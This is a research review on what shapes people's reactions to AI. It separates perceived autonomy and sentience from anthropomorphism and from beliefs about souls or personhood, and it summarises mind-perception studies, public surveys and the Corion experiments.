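# What drives reactions to AI: separating autonomy and sentience from anthropomorphism and from beliefs about souls, personhood and magic

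## Why "human-like" explains too little

People react to artificial intelligence (AI) systems with concern, fear, trust or attachment. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction often attribute these reactions to human-likeness, the loose overall impression that a thing resembles a human in looks, speech, behaviour or mind. The reactions may also come from what people think a system can do or feel, from some people's tendency to see human traits in almost anything, or from some people's beliefs about souls, persons or magic that leave room for machines. This research concerns what people perceive and believe, and it does not settle whether any AI is sentient.

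Suppose two assistants book the same train journey equally well. One prints its answers under the label "Assistant 2". The other is called Maya, has a warm voice, says it is in a good mood today, and moves the traveller to a quieter carriage without being asked. Suppose travellers thank Maya and trust it with more of their plans, but also find it slightly unnerving. It is true that they react this way because Maya is more human-like, but that explanation fits its name, voice, expressed moods and initiative equally well. A designer who wants to keep the trust and remove the unease can't use it to work out which of these to change.

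### Taking human-likeness apart

Experimenters can vary such features separately. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) used eight versions of one chatbot, each combining a human photo or a picture of a computer, a human name or the label "bot#156", and friendly small talk or detached, procedural language. The experimenters expected the picture and name to affect users' quick impressions, and the verbal style to engage slower, more deliberate thinking. If they are right, "human-like" covers at least two psychological routes, even without considering feelings or initiative.

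A rating of human-likeness reveals little about what produced it. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a cross-country experiment in which about 2,400 users rated a chatbot whose design characteristics and conversational sociability were varied. More human-like design characteristics alone raised the "humanlike" rating by 0.20, more sociable conversation alone raised it by 0.18, and the two together raised it by 0.39. Because the two changes had nearly the same effect, someone who saw only the rating could not tell which one had produced it. Neither change affected how users judged the capabilities that matter for factual accuracy.

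In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) tested eleven features, including autonomy, emotion expression, command of human language and type of body. They showed 1,163 US participants pairs of imaginary artificial beings that differed at random on up to seven of these features, and asked which being it would be more morally wrong to harm. This design, called a conjoint experiment, allows researchers to estimate each feature's effect while the others vary. All eleven features made harm seem more wrong. A human-like body had one of the largest effects, along with four features they group as prosocial: expressing emotions, recognising them, cooperating and acting on moral judgements.

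Based on that result, Maya's moods and initiative should each lead people to give it some moral consideration, independently of the other. But the experiment measured only moral consideration, and a feature can make one reaction more favorable and another less so. Ladak and colleagues cite work by Złotowski and colleagues, who found that people felt more uneasy about autonomous robots than non-autonomous ones.

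### Cues, attributions, beliefs and reactions

Much of the confusion clears once four levels are kept apart:

- Cues are whatever an observer can notice in a system or read in its description, such as a name, a voice or a sentence stating that the system chooses its own goals.
- Attributed capacities are what the observer concludes the system can do or feel. A traveller who hears Maya's cheerful remark and decides that Maya is enjoying the day has moved from a cue to an attribution.
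- Standing tendencies and beliefs are what the observer brought along before meeting the system.
- Reactions are what follows: moral consideration (treating a being's interests as mattering for its own sake), perceived threat, trust, use, and support for policies such as a ban.

Autonomy is the capacity to set goals and to choose and start actions without being directed. Sentience is the capacity to sense and feel, including pleasure and pain. People can respond only to the capacities they think a machine has, whether or not it has them, so in research on reactions both count as attributed capacities. Ladak and colleagues deliberately kept cues separate from attributions. Their descriptions used "emotion expression" rather than "feeling emotions" so that people who think no AI could feel anything could still answer based on the behaviour.

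Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, is harder to place because researchers use the word for a design (the human photo), an inference (the user decides the chatbot is friendly) or a person's general habit of seeing minds in trees and cars. Beliefs about souls, personhood and magic belong to the observer. Someone may believe that machines can have souls or spirits (techno-animism) or that an AI is a person in the everyday, moral or legal sense, or may have the impression that what it does is magical. A cue can still trigger these beliefs and impressions. For example, a chatbot that speaks in a dead relative's voice might bring out a belief in spirits that the user seldom thinks about.

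The simplest account, which may not always hold, is that people notice a cue, attribute a capacity to the AI and react accordingly, with their beliefs affecting how they read the cue. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite the Computers Are Social Actors theory, on which people apply social habits to computers automatically, without deliberately crediting them with human traits. On that theory, a traveller might thank Maya without holding any view about its mind. A study that records only cues and reactions cannot distinguish this traveller from one who thinks Maya has feelings.

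### How people divide up a mind

Mind perception is an observer's judgement of which mental capacities another being has. Much of the research on AI measures it with two scales from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a short paper by the Harvard psychologists Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). They asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each visitor chose a survey on one of 18 mental capacities or six personal judgements (Gray, Gray and Wegner, *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 2007). A visitor who chose pain, for example, went through all 78 pairs of characters and judged which of each pair was more able to feel it.

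The three psychologists used 2,399 completed surveys to compute each character's average rating on each capacity. They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales on which many ratings rise and fall together. They found two scales, experience and agency. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities, and accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Agency covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8 percent. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

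The small second scale predicted different judgments from the first. Characters with more agency seemed more deserving of punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience), while characters with more experience seemed more painful to harm (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Belief that a character has a soul correlated with both scales. These correlations across 13 characters don't show what causes what, but they are a reason to be careful about treating attributed capacities and belief in souls as independent influences.

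Other psychologists have disputed the number of scales ever since. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the 2007 respondents had compared characters on a single capacity, so that their answers showed how beings differ and left open which capacities people think belong together. Weisman and her co-authors turned the task round. In their first study each participant judged either a beetle or a robot on 40 capacities, and a later study extended this to 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler. Four studies gave the same three clusters:

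- body, with hunger, pain and fear;
- heart, with guilt, pride and embarrassment;
- mind, with memory, sight and communication.

When Weisman and her colleagues used the 2007 method, they also found the dimensions of agency and experience. Weisman said the two frameworks could work together in the Stanford News article *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*.

*How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three dimensions: affect, moral and mental regulation, and reality interaction (perceiving, learning, communicating and acting). Malle thought the original agency scale mixed different kinds of capacity, since memory and emotion recognition are not obviously forms of agency, and in his data it split in two. When he instead asked which capacities people would want a robot to have, he found five dimensions. Positive and negative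 feelings formed separate dimensions, as did moral and social thinking. The five-part result is weaker because his preferred statistical test again indicated three components, and he chose five because the three made no sense.

At the other extreme, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, argued for one dimension, running from no mind to a highly developed mind. Their student participants each rated at least 40 entities, and one component explained between 80 and 85 percent of the variation in every study. The result was the same whether participants answered capacity by capacity or entity by entity, which counts against the idea that question order alone decides the outcome. But the four studies used only 11 capacities in total, and one used as few as six. They concede that such a short list makes it harder to find more than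 one dimension. The first factor in 2007 was also about as dominant as theirs, so part of the disagreement is over whether to keep a small second factor.

How people perceive minds also varies by culture. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) found two factors, agency and experience, in American and Canadian samples, but three in Fiji, where the additional factor concerned social relationships.

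None of the factors in these lists matches autonomy or sentience, and for reactions to AI that matters more than the exact number of factors. In the data of Weisman and colleagues, four items that sound like parts of autonomy were spread across three factors, with having free will under body, exercising self-restraint under heart, and making choices and working toward a goal under mind. Sentience was also spread across all three, with pain under body, embarrassment under heart and seeing under mind. Agency and experience are useful scales for comparing one AI with another, but researchers who want to know about autonomy or sentience have to ask about those two things directly.

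### Fourteen AI systems and a rock

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for real products. Its 975 US participants each saw a picture and a two-sentence description of about half of 26 entities, then rated them on scales from 0 to 100. Fourteen of the entities were AIs, and the rest ranged from a plate to an adult human. Two questions measured agency (planning and self-control), two measured experience (pain and pleasure), and four covered moral agency (whether the entity can act rightly or wrongly) and moral patiency (whether others can wrong it or treat it well).

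| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Where the highest AI stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy (21.9) | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy (39.4) | About level with a chicken |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner (4.9) | Jennie (16.9) | Above a river, far below an ant |
| Moral agency | Roomba (23.2) | Tesla Full Self-Driving car (54.6) | About level with a chimpanzee |
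| Moral patiency | Roomba (18.4) | Jennie (35.9) | Below an ant |

Participants' average ratings of the capacity for pleasure and pain did not differ significantly between ChatGPT and a rock. These averages may hide a minority who see ChatGPT differently. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10 percent of Americans said they believed ChatGPT was sentient.

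Human-likeness probably affects how people rate AIs, but it cannot by itself explain which AIs were rated highest. Sophia, a humanoid robot with a face and gestures, came near the top of the AIs on all four ratings but first on none. A board-game program was rated highest on agency, a mechanical dog on experience and moral patiency, and a car on moral agency.

The capacities people attributed to AIs did not fully account for the moral ratings either. Each extra point of experience went with 0.43 more points of moral patiency, and each extra point of agency with 0.20 more. Together, experience and agency explained only 18 percent of the variation in moral patiency among the AIs and 11 percent of the variation in moral agency. Cicero was rated highest on agency, but only Roomba and AlphaZero, another game-playing program, were rated lower on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suspect that ratings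 of moral agency also depend on how much harm a system could do, as with a car, and that having a physical body raises moral patiency. The four AIs rated highest on moral patiency all had physical bodies.

These are guesses, because the study compared finished products that differ in many ways at once. Jennie is lifelike, sold for companionship, shaped like a puppy and able to respond to touch, and no analysis of these ratings could show which of those traits led people to credit it with a little more feeling. The two-sentence descriptions also influenced the ratings. Participants read that Cicero can "negotiate, cooperate, and use deceptive strategies", and many would have known little else about it.

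### What nobody has yet separated

Pauketat and colleagues state the problem most directly. They call human-likeness a "nebulous and shifting concept" and warn that relying on it may hide the capacities that produce a reaction. They give the example of one human-like robot in two situations. If someone has harmed the robot, observers may think about whether it feels. If the robot is about to make a decision they depend on, they may think about whether it governs itself. The robot is equally human-like in both cases, so its human-likeness cannot explain why the reactions differ.

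In experiments with a fictional assistant called Corion, describing it as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did, while describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more. The paper reporting these experiments lists anthropomorphism and beliefs about AI souls, personhood or "magic" as factors that still have to be separated from autonomy and sentience.

A person who reads that Corion feels pleasure in a cool breeze may conclude that it is sentient. The same sentence may also make Corion seem more like a human or more like a person, or suggest to some readers that it has something like a soul, and any of these could be what raises their concern. Pauketat and colleagues measured techno-animist beliefs and the general tendency to anthropomorphise in their first two experiments, and the effects remained after they adjusted for both. They left both questionnaires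 out of the later two experiments, the only ones in which autonomy and sentience varied together.

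## Autonomy and sentience as separate capacities

Researchers have to separate autonomy from sentience before they can separate either one from beliefs about souls, persons or magic. Both terms have short definitions, but in everyday speech "sentience" covers much of what "autonomy" means.

### Autonomy, automation and intelligence

A machine becomes more autonomous as it makes more of its own decisions, from how to carry out a step, to which steps to take, to what goal to pursue. A self-driving car, for example, chooses its lane and speed, but the passenger chooses the destination. In robotics, "autonomy" often means only that a machine works more or less independently of its human operator. A dishwasher meets that standard, since it fills, heats, washes and drains with nobody in the room. But its makers set every step in advance, so it is automated rather than self-governing.

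Intelligence, the ability to solve problems, can be high even when autonomy is low. A chess program may beat every human player and still play only when someone starts a game. A cat solves far fewer problems but decides for itself whether to hunt, sleep or leave the room.

Some philosophers define autonomy more strictly. On Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, people act autonomously when they act on desires they want to have, so a smoker who gives in to an unwanted craving does not. A machine would need desires to meet this definition, and if desire involves feeling, it would also need sentience. The looser definition allows for autonomy without sentience because it leaves open whether a machine has to want its goals.

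### Sentience, expression and consciousness

Sentience requires more than detecting one's surroundings. A smoke alarm detects smoke, but it presumably doesn't experience the smell.

Emotional expression is behaviour, and it can occur without feeling. A companion chatbot can write that it is heartbroken whether or not it feels anything, and a person in severe pain can keep a straight face. Some theorists treat emotions as bodily events, such as sweating or a racing heart, but Pauketat and colleagues use "sentience" for the inner state. They also point out that experiences which seem simple to humans have components that can occur separately. People with pain asymbolia, for example, report being in pain but do not mind it. Hunger involves a biological body, a physical need, a sensation and an emotion, and an AI might have one of these without the others. Asking people whether an AI can feel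 hungry is therefore a poor way to find out whether they think it is sentient, although hunger is a standard item on the experience scale.

Self-awareness is the ability to think about oneself as a being with thoughts and a past. A newborn probably has little self-awareness, but almost everyone accepts that it can feel pain.

Consciousness in the wider sense is harder to separate from sentience because researchers define the two differently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, meaning there is "something it is like" to be the system, and sentience as the capacity for positive or negative experiences. A being that saw colours but never liked or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient. Pauketat and colleagues include sensing in their definition of sentience, so they could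 count the same being as sentient. Most of the examples people argue about involve pain or pleasure, where the definitions agree.

### Four test cases

A calculator has neither capacity. It does nothing until someone presses a key, and there is no reason to think it feels the key.

A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy and no sentience. It finds its way round a room without anyone steering it, but it can't decide to do something other than clean. Its owner may still pity it. In IO+'s *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, the psychologist Sari Nijssen says it is unhelpful to feel sorry for a vacuum cleaner for having to clean dirty rooms and bumping into things. Pauketat and colleagues also class ChatGPT as autonomous but not sentient. This is a broad use of "autonomous", since a chatbot that only answers when someone writes to it does less on its own initiative than a vacuum cleaner on a timer.

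Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is their example of an AI with both capacities. He is an odd choice for sentience, because he says for most of the series that he has no emotions. Viewers who think of him as sentient may be responding to his choices and curiosity more than to feelings. Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her*, fits better because she falls in love with her user and later leaves him.

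The usual candidate for sentience without autonomy is a brain organoid, a small cluster of human brain cells that scientists grow in a laboratory. Nobody knows whether any organoid can feel, but if one can, it is sentient with almost no way to choose or start an action.

Pauketat and colleagues think this combination is the hardest of the four to imagine. This is probably because people can't observe feeling directly and instead infer it from actions such as flinching, crying, reaching and avoiding. If something starts no actions, they have no such evidence that it feels. In one experiment that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people attributed more sentience after watching shapes move about a screen as if pursuing a goal.

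A being that can feel also seems to have goals. If it is in pain, it presumably wants the pain to stop, and wanting something is close to having an aim. Ordinary life offers few examples of sentience without autonomy. A completely paralysed person can't act but can still make decisions, and a baby controls very little but still kicks and turns its head. Sentient machines in fiction nearly always make choices too. Pauketat and colleagues quote a character in *Star Trek: Voyager* whose world considers artificial lifeforms "sentient and responsible for their actions", as though one followed from the other. Sentience without autonomy may still be possible, but a participant who reads about such an AI in an experiment has no familiar example to compare it with.

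### What people mean by the two words

Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with a total of 374 US adults to test whether the scholarly definitions match how other people understand the terms.

In the first study, 124 people defined "autonomy" and "sentience" in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, but also with thinking, awareness and consciousness.

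In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how closely they related to each word. The answers for autonomy formed a narrow set that fit the scholarly definition well: free will, independence from others, self-control, changing one's goals and making one's own choices. For sentience, people gave most weight to pain and pleasure, moods, and positive and negative states, but they also included self-awareness, thinking about one's own thoughts, human-like intelligence, being alive and free will.

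Free will appears on both lists, so researchers can mistake an effect of autonomy for an effect of sentience. Suppose a researcher tells half the people in a study that an assistant can feel pain, and they then find it more threatening. If they assume that a being that feels also has a will of its own, that will may be what worries them. The reverse mistake is less likely, because the participants did not describe autonomy in terms of feeling. This asymmetry appeared in the Corion experiments, where describing the assistant as sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience.

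A researcher can reduce the problem by stating that the assistant feels but cannot choose, and by asking participants afterwards what they think it can do. Neither step solves the problem completely. Someone who considers free will part of sentience may find the description contradictory and ignore half of it. Pauketat and colleagues tested their descriptions on 150 people in the third pilot before using them, and the results supported the wording.

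Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Participants rated Ray's capacities on seven-point scales and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. Each extra point for the capacity to feel was associated with 76 percent higher odds of a yes, compared with 40 percent for perceiving and acting on the world, which included moving on its own. The link with social and moral abilities was too weak to distinguish from chance. People may have seen feeling in Ray and concluded that it had a mind, or decided that it had a mind and then rated its feelings to match. Either way, they tied having a mind more closely to feeling than to acting, which helps to explain why people include so much in their idea of sentience.

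### Experiments that changed one capacity

Three well-known experiments on reactions to autonomous or sentient machines appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their participants judged either robots of the time or hypothetical machines.

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, studied why human-like robots unnerve people. They first showed passers-by in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, filmed either with its face visible or from behind, with only its wiring and components showing. People who saw the face felt slightly more uneasy (1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5). They also thought Kaspar was more able to feel pain and fear, but no more able to plan or control itself. Since the face changed both Kaspar's looks and its apparent ability to feel, either could have caused the unease.

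The second experiment removed appearance altogether. In it, 45 people each read one of three descriptions of an imaginary supercomputer, the Delta-Cray.

| What participants read | Perceived experience | Perceived agency | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like a normal computer, but much more powerful | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Acts independently, controls itself and plans ahead | 1.03 | 3.97 | 1.36 |
| Feels hunger, fear and other emotions | 4.53 | 1.83 | 3.27 |

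Only the computer with feelings made people uneasy. The descriptions seem to have separated the two capacities perfectly, which is surprising given how much the later pilot participants read into sentience. One likely reason is that Gray and Wegner measured agency with only two questions, about planning and self-control. A participant who thought that a frightened computer must have free will could not report it. The description of feelings also changed ratings of feelings by 3.5 points, while the description of agency changed ratings of agency by only 2.1, so part of the difference in unease may be due to the first description being stronger. With about 15 people in each group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

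Gray and Wegner propose that machines that seem to feel are unsettling because they break a deep expectation that machines can do things but not feel them. If so, a human who can't feel should be unsettling too. In a third experiment, people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings scored 2.88 for unease, against 1.98 for the man who could not plan and 1.88 for the normal man. This is good support for the explanation. If the explanation is right, the effect may be weaker now than in 2012, because people who have spent years with chatbots that talk about their moods may no longer find a feeling machine so unexpected.

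Autonomy can also trouble people. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) compared reactions to autonomous and non-autonomous robots. People saw the autonomous robots as a greater threat, both to human safety and resources and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more negative about robots in general and more willing to support halting robotics research. The two kinds of threat together accounted for the more negative attitudes, which included feeling nervous or uneasy about dealing with robots.

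Two differences between the studies could explain why autonomy caused unease in 2017 and agency caused almost none in 2012. A supercomputer that plans ahead is still recognisably a computer, and it gives people little reason to think about their jobs or about what makes humans special. Gray and Wegner also asked how creepy one machine was, while Złotowski and colleagues asked about robots in general. People can be calm about one machine with a capacity and still worry about what such machines will do to society.

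In a 2019 study of moral care, Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked adults whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a human-looking robot that the researchers had humanised to varying degrees, or a robot that was plainly a machine (*Robot saved, people take the hit*, an account from Paulus's university, LMU Munich). Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot when they read that it had its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions (*What is the value of a robot life?*, a 2019 release from Nijssen's university, Radboud).

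The result shows that describing a robot's inner life can make people hesitate to destroy it. It is often summarized as showing that robots who feel deserve care, but it does not isolate sentience, because the description included thoughts as well as pain, and the robot described this way also looked human. Appearance alone can affect reactions in opposite ways. IO+ reports that adults were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but distrusted that appearance when the robot had to save them.

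Kitchens and Meier (2025), whose work Pauketat and colleagues summarise, found that people were more afraid of an AI with both cognitive and emotional capacities than of one with only cognitive or only emotional capacities. The study did not test autonomy and sentience as defined above, since a system can reason well about goals that someone else has set. But it suggests that the effect of emotional capacities depends on what else the AI can do. An experiment that varies one capacity and leaves participants to guess the other can't detect this.

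### What people believe about actual systems

Studies of imaginary machines do not show how many people think any real AI is sentient. The longest-running evidence on that question comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* They surveyed 3,500 US adults in nationally representative samples, once in late 2021 and twice in 2023, and defined sentience on each page that used the word. In each wave, between 18 and 20 percent said that some existing robot or AI was sentient, but only half as many said so when asked about ChatGPT by name. Perhaps some respondents pictured a more advanced system they had heard about but never used.

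The share of respondents who thought sentient AI already existed barely changed between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT was released in between. But the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. In 2023, 69 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, although 71 percent agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect.

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults for probabilities. They used the term "subjective experience", which covers both consciousness and sentience. The table gives the median answers.

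| Chance that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The average answers for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at 12 percent for researchers and 16 percent for the public, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. That fits the AIMS result, in which about one in five people said that sentient AI exists. The median forecast of arrival within five years does not fit well with the median probability of 30 percent by 2034, most likely because the two surveys used different terms and different kinds of question. Both surveys are also more than two years old and do not measure how people see the systems of 2026.

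Dreksler and colleagues also found signs that the public connects sentience with ability. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. The researchers had no such majority for any task on the list. People who hold the public's view might take an AI's success at such work as evidence that it is sentient, or decide that it can't really be doing the work.

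Both groups also agreed that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. Holding something accountable makes little sense unless it can choose, so they were apparently imagining an AI with some capacity for autonomy, although the question mentioned only experience. Yet giving such an AI autonomy, or civil and political rights, was among the proposals they supported least.

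Beliefs of this kind may also affect how people relate to a real system. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited 46 people at fairs, shops, a museum and other public places. Half read that an AI companion called Jackie thinks and has a warm personality based on "deep mind and emotion". The others read that Jackie computes, and simulates social functions without mind or emotion. Everyone then chatted with the same Replika companion for 15 minutes and rated its potential as a companion.

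Most participants were sceptical. Participants who had read that Jackie had a mind rated Jackie somewhat higher for closeness, meaning that they could imagine feeling in step with it, caring for it and being cared for. They rated it no higher for enrichment, the sense that its company could inspire or improve them. The evidence is fragile because the group was small and the manipulation checks were weak. Banks and Li also coded participants' accounts of the chat for signs that they saw a mind in Jackie, and found no difference between the two groups.

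The description also gave Jackie both thought and emotion, so the comparison can't show which mattered. To separate them, Banks and Li used participants' beliefs about AI from before they had read anything. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' ratings of AI averaged 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. People who credited AI with more experience tended to see more potential for closeness with Jackie, while people who credited it with more agency tended to see more potential for enrichment. Banks and Li had not planned this analysis, and the closeness and enrichment ratings were strongly correlated (0.78), so a larger study needs to confirm the split. If it holds, a companion that seems to feel and one that seems to think for itself would appeal to people for different reasons, even if both scored the same for human-likeness.

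## Experiments that vary autonomy and sentience in the same AI

Most experiments on autonomous or sentient machines varied one capacity and left participants to guess at the other. Pauketat and colleagues varied both in the same machine, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. Experiment 1 varied its autonomy, Experiment 2 its sentience, and Experiments 3 and 4 both together. Their paper appeared in April 2026 in the proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses for all four experiments. They predicted that each capacity would make people see more of a mind in Corion, give AIs more moral consideration and find AI more threatening, and that a Corion with both capacities would produce the strongest reactions.

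### The versions of Corion

Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants read seven statements that described Corion as either having or lacking a capacity, then a short story in which a breeze cools the room.

| Version | Examples of the statements | What happens in the breeze |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Can turn itself on at any time; acts completely independently of others | Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat |
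| Not autonomous | Can never turn itself on; does not act independently of others | Corion is off and stays off until someone turns it on for a new calculation |
| Sentient | Has "unlimited sensing capacities"; has moods from mild irritation to intense excitement | Corion feels intense pleasure and stays content and relaxed for a long time |
| Not sentient | Has no sensing capacities, moods or emotions | Corion feels nothing and never experiences the temperature |

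In Experiments 3 and 4, each participant read about an AI with autonomy, sentience, both, or neither. The statements about autonomy and those about sentience appeared side by side, and a single story combined the two capacities. The Corion with both turned itself on, enjoyed the cool air, and stopped its calculations to read about the wind.

An account of Corion's working day followed the description. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss told Corion that it was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while all its colleagues could stop.

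No participant read a description of Corion that left both its autonomy and its sentience unspecified. Each effect is therefore the difference in reactions between a Corion that has a capacity and one that conspicuously lacks it. People's ideas about an ordinary AI assistant are vaguer, and their reactions to it might fall anywhere between those two.

The participants were US adults from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay. The advertisement mentioned only a "Social Science Study", to avoid attracting people with strong interests in AI. After exclusions, the four experiments had 254, 256, 741 and 1,451 participants, and nobody took part twice. About half were women, around 70 percent were white, and on average they were in their late thirties or early forties and somewhat liberal. The share who worked with AI rose from 12 percent in Experiment 1 to 24 percent in Experiment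 4.

Pauketat and colleagues report that 114 people in Experiment 4 who read about a Corion with neither capacity failed the attention check. That number is an error, because they recruited 1,530 people and kept 1,451, so they lost only 79 in all, 13 of them to a technical fault. The figures add up if the number is 14. Losing 114 people from one group would matter, but the other three groups lost 9, 22 and 21 to the attention check, so with 14 the groups are still comparable.

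### What participants rated

Three of the seven ratings concerned Corion itself, on scales from 0 to 100. Six questions measured perceived autonomy (for example, whether Corion can decide its own goals), and six measured perceived sentience (whether it can feel pain or perceive with its senses). Another six measured mind perception through both emotional and cognitive capacities, such as having feelings and thinking analytically.

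The other four ratings concerned robots and AIs in general, on scales from 1 to 7:

- moral treatment, with six statements, for example that robots and AIs deserve respect and that it is wrong to damage them without their consent;
- scope of justice, with three statements about whether considerations of fairness apply to them;
- perceived harm, with three statements, for example that they may harm future generations;
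- AI caution, with three statements of support for bans, for example a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans.

Someone can accept that Corion feels pleasure and still see no reason to treat other AIs differently. Ratings of AIs in general should therefore change less than ratings of Corion. When they do change, participants have generalized from one imaginary assistant to AIs as a group.

### Guessing the capacity that was left out

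The descriptions had the intended effect. In Experiment 1, average perceived autonomy was 12 for the Corion without autonomy and 75 for the Corion with it. In Experiment 2, average perceived sentience was 6 for the Corion without sentience and 69 for the Corion with it. The 14 real AIs that Ladak and colleagues asked about scored far lower for agency and experience than the autonomous and sentient versions of Corion. The questions were different, but the gap is so wide that these versions are best thought of as possible future machines. The high ratings also show only that participants went along with the description they had just read.

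Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The 63-point gap in perceived autonomy gives a *d* of 3.20. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who read about the autonomous Corion will give the higher autonomy rating about 99 times in 100. With a *d* of 1.30, the person from the group with the higher average will score higher about 82 times in 100, and with a *d* of 0.30 about 58 times, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

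Pauketat and colleagues' descriptions of one capacity also changed participants' beliefs about the other, which they had read nothing about. In Experiment 1, participants rated the autonomous Corion about 30 points higher for sentience than the Corion without autonomy (*d* = 1.30). In Experiment 2, they rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy than the Corion without sentience (*d* = 1.64).

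Some of the spillover in Experiment 1 may come from the wording of the stories. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when the room cools, so it must notice the temperature, and the sentience questions include whether it can perceive with its senses. Its sudden interest in wind also looks like curiosity. The sentient Corion's story contains much less that suggests autonomy, because Corion only enjoys the breeze and relaxes. Yet sentience produced the larger spillover, so the wording can't explain why people infer autonomy from sentience more readily than the reverse. A better-matched pair of stories might show a bigger difference.

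### Reading about both capacities

Most of the spillover disappeared when participants read about both capacities. Pauketat and colleagues report the effects in Experiments 3 and 4 as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in a rating that one description accounts for after excluding the variation explained by the other. Describing Corion as sentient accounted for 5 percent of the variation in perceived autonomy in Experiment 3 and 4 percent in Experiment 4. Describing it as autonomous accounted for 2 percent of the variation in perceived sentience in both experiments. Each description accounted for 62 to 74 percent of the variation in ratings of the capacity it was meant to change.

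The two kinds of effect size are hard to compare by eye, so the table gives every effect as *d*. The values for Experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from the published test statistics. Brackets mark effects that are not statistically significant.

| Rating | Exp. 1: autonomy | Exp. 2: sentience | Exp. 3: autonomy | Exp. 3: sentience | Exp. 4: autonomy | Exp. 4: sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
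| Perceived autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 | 3.31 | 0.44 | 2.54 | 0.42 |
| Perceived sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 | 0.25 | 3.35 | 0.24 | 2.55 |
| Mind perception | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.81 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 1.96 |
| Moral treatment | 0.44 | (0.24) | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Scope of justice | 0.33 | 0.26 | (0.14) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | (about 0) | 0.11 | (about 0) |
| AI caution | (0.12) | 0.30 | (about 0) | −0.15 | (about 0) | (about 0) |

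The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to a little over 0.4, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience fell from 1.30 to about 0.25. People can evidently distinguish the two ideas when someone spells them out. In Experiments 1 and 2, they were mostly inferring the trait they hadn't been told about. Any study that describes a machine as feeling without mentioning whether it governs itself probably leaves people to make the same kind of inference.

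A little spillover between autonomy and sentience remained. Some people may count free will as part of sentience, as participants in the pilot studies did, and so doubt that an assistant with feelings could have no choice at all. The autonomy-only version also contains a small contradiction, because Corion has no senses but still responds to the breeze. Readers who noticed this might reasonably have concluded that it could sense something.

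In the first three experiments, the descriptions carried the labels "autonomy" and "sentience". Pauketat and colleagues worried that these words might conflict with participants' own understanding of them, so they removed the labels in Experiment 4 and roughly doubled the sample. The spillover hardly changed. Each description's effect on the capacity it described was smaller than in Experiment 3, at about 2.5 instead of 3.3, perhaps because the labels had made the descriptions easier to understand. But participants could still separate autonomy from sentience without the labels.

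### Mind perception

Sentience affected mind perception more than autonomy did in every comparison, and its effect was about three times as large in Experiments 3 and 4. As predicted, the Corion with both capacities got the highest ratings and the Corion with neither got the lowest.

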